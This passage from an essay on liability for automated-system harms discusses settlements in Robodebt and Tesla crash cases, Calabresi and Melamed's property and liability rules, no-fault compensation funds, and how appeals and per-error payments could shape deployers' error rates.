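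Although these sums are large for one arrest, they are a small part of a city's budget, and taxpayers pay them. The change to police rules in Williams's settlement probably helped other people in Detroit more than the money did.

Robodebt shows how little each person may receive when hundreds of thousands have a claim. The first settlement, which a court approved in 2021, included A$112 million in compensation on top of refunds and cancelled debts. That averages roughly A$260 for each of about 433,000 people, before legal costs. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, after the Royal Commission had uncovered more about what officials knew. By then, ten years had passed since ministers announced the scheme, and most of those responsible had moved on. A manager deciding today whether to check a data match is unlikely to be deterred by compensation that a different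 government will pay in ten years.

Settlements also leave the legal standard unclear. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla's crash suits often end in dismissal or settlement. In 2023 a Tesla using the company's Full Self-Driving system killed Johna Story, 71, as she directed traffic around an earlier crash on an Arizona highway. Her daughter sued, and Tesla settled on undisclosed terms, according to The Next Web's *Tesla settles a fatal Full Self-Driving crash lawsuit*. The family was entitled to settle, but this left other pedestrians without a court ruling on whether the system was defective. They may learn more from the federal regulator, which is still investigating whether Tesla's cameras can detect hazards in sun glare, dust or fog, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*.

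### Paying for a risk without asking

If every victim received prompt and full payment, a deployer might say that it had treated bystanders fairly even though they never agreed to the risk. In 1972, the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed provided the standard way to analyse this claim by distinguishing two ways of protecting something a person is entitled to.

Under a property rule, nobody may take something unless its owner agrees to the price. A house normally has this protection. Under a liability rule, others may take or damage it if they pay a price set by a court or other public body. Accident law mostly works this way, since drivers pay if they injure someone rather than buying permission beforehand from everyone they might hit.

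Calabresi and Melamed saw a practical need for liability rules because drivers could not negotiate with every pedestrian beforehand. Hansson's objection to giving every exposed person a veto is similar. A robotaxi company could not negotiate with every pedestrian either, so a liability rule is the only realistic way to allow a fleet. Paying the people it harms also makes the fleet's risks fairer. George Fletcher's test of one-sided risks also supports compensating them.

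A court sets the compensation, and the amount may be far less than the victim thinks her loss is worth. A claimant might refuse to go three months without benefits even for £5,000. If a court orders the agency to pay the £1,200 it withheld, plus interest, she bears the rest of the loss without having agreed to it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, so any payment goes to other people and cannot compensate her. Compensation also does nothing for people who avoid a street or stop claiming a benefit because they fear a mistake.

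If deployers only had to pay for every wrong afterwards, they would also gain a power that the law normally withholds. Calabresi and Melamed asked why the law punishes thieves instead of just charging them the value of what they take. They answered that a thief who only had to pay would turn the owner's property rule into a liability rule. A police force that budgeted for a hundred wrongful arrests a year, and paid for each one, would do something similar with people's liberty.

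Some AI uses can operate under a property rule because the deployer can identify the people affected and ask for their consent. Illinois requires private companies to get written consent before they collect a scan of someone's face geometry. A shop can ask customers who want to use face recognition to enrol, but it cannot easily ask everyone who walks past. Where asking is impossible, compensation is a good reason to accept a risk that is already low and widely shared, but a weak one if an inexpensive precaution would have prevented the harm.

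### Funds and appeals

A no-fault fund pays victims without requiring them to prove that anyone did anything wrong. The United States has run one for vaccine injuries since 1988, financed by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. It pays $250,000 for a death, a tiny fraction of what the Florida jury awarded.

A fund financed by a flat levy compensates people but does little to set the error rate. Suppose five robotaxi companies each cause $2 million of injuries a year and share the $10 million cost equally. If one company halves its injuries, the total falls to $9 million and each company pays $1.8 million. The safer company has prevented $1 million of harm but saves only $200,000. Charging each company according to its own record would restore the incentive to prevent injuries, though small companies would have too few crashes for a reliable record.

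In Britain, a 2018 law requires a self-driving car's insurer to pay anyone injured when the car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. An injured pedestrian therefore does not have to investigate the software. The insurer is better able to do so because it handles many claims, and it can charge more for cars that crash more often.

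For a frozen account or a stopped benefit, a quick appeal is usually worth more than damages years later, because it costs little and can restore the money before the rent is due. But appeals let the deployer correct one case and leave its threshold unchanged, as happened when Australian tribunals repeatedly rejected Robodebt's averaging. They also help only people who know they can appeal.

Appeals would affect the error rate more if each successful one cost the deployer money. An agency could pay a fixed sum for every wrongful suspension, without asking for proof of loss, and deduct the total from the savings it reports. If HMRC had paid £250 to each of the 8,000 eligible families who lost child benefit without warning, the total would have been £2 million instead of the £3,200 it had paid by April 2026. That is still far less than the £60 million HMRC expected to save, so it might not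 have stopped the scheme. But whoever dropped the employment check would have had to budget for the resulting mistakes.
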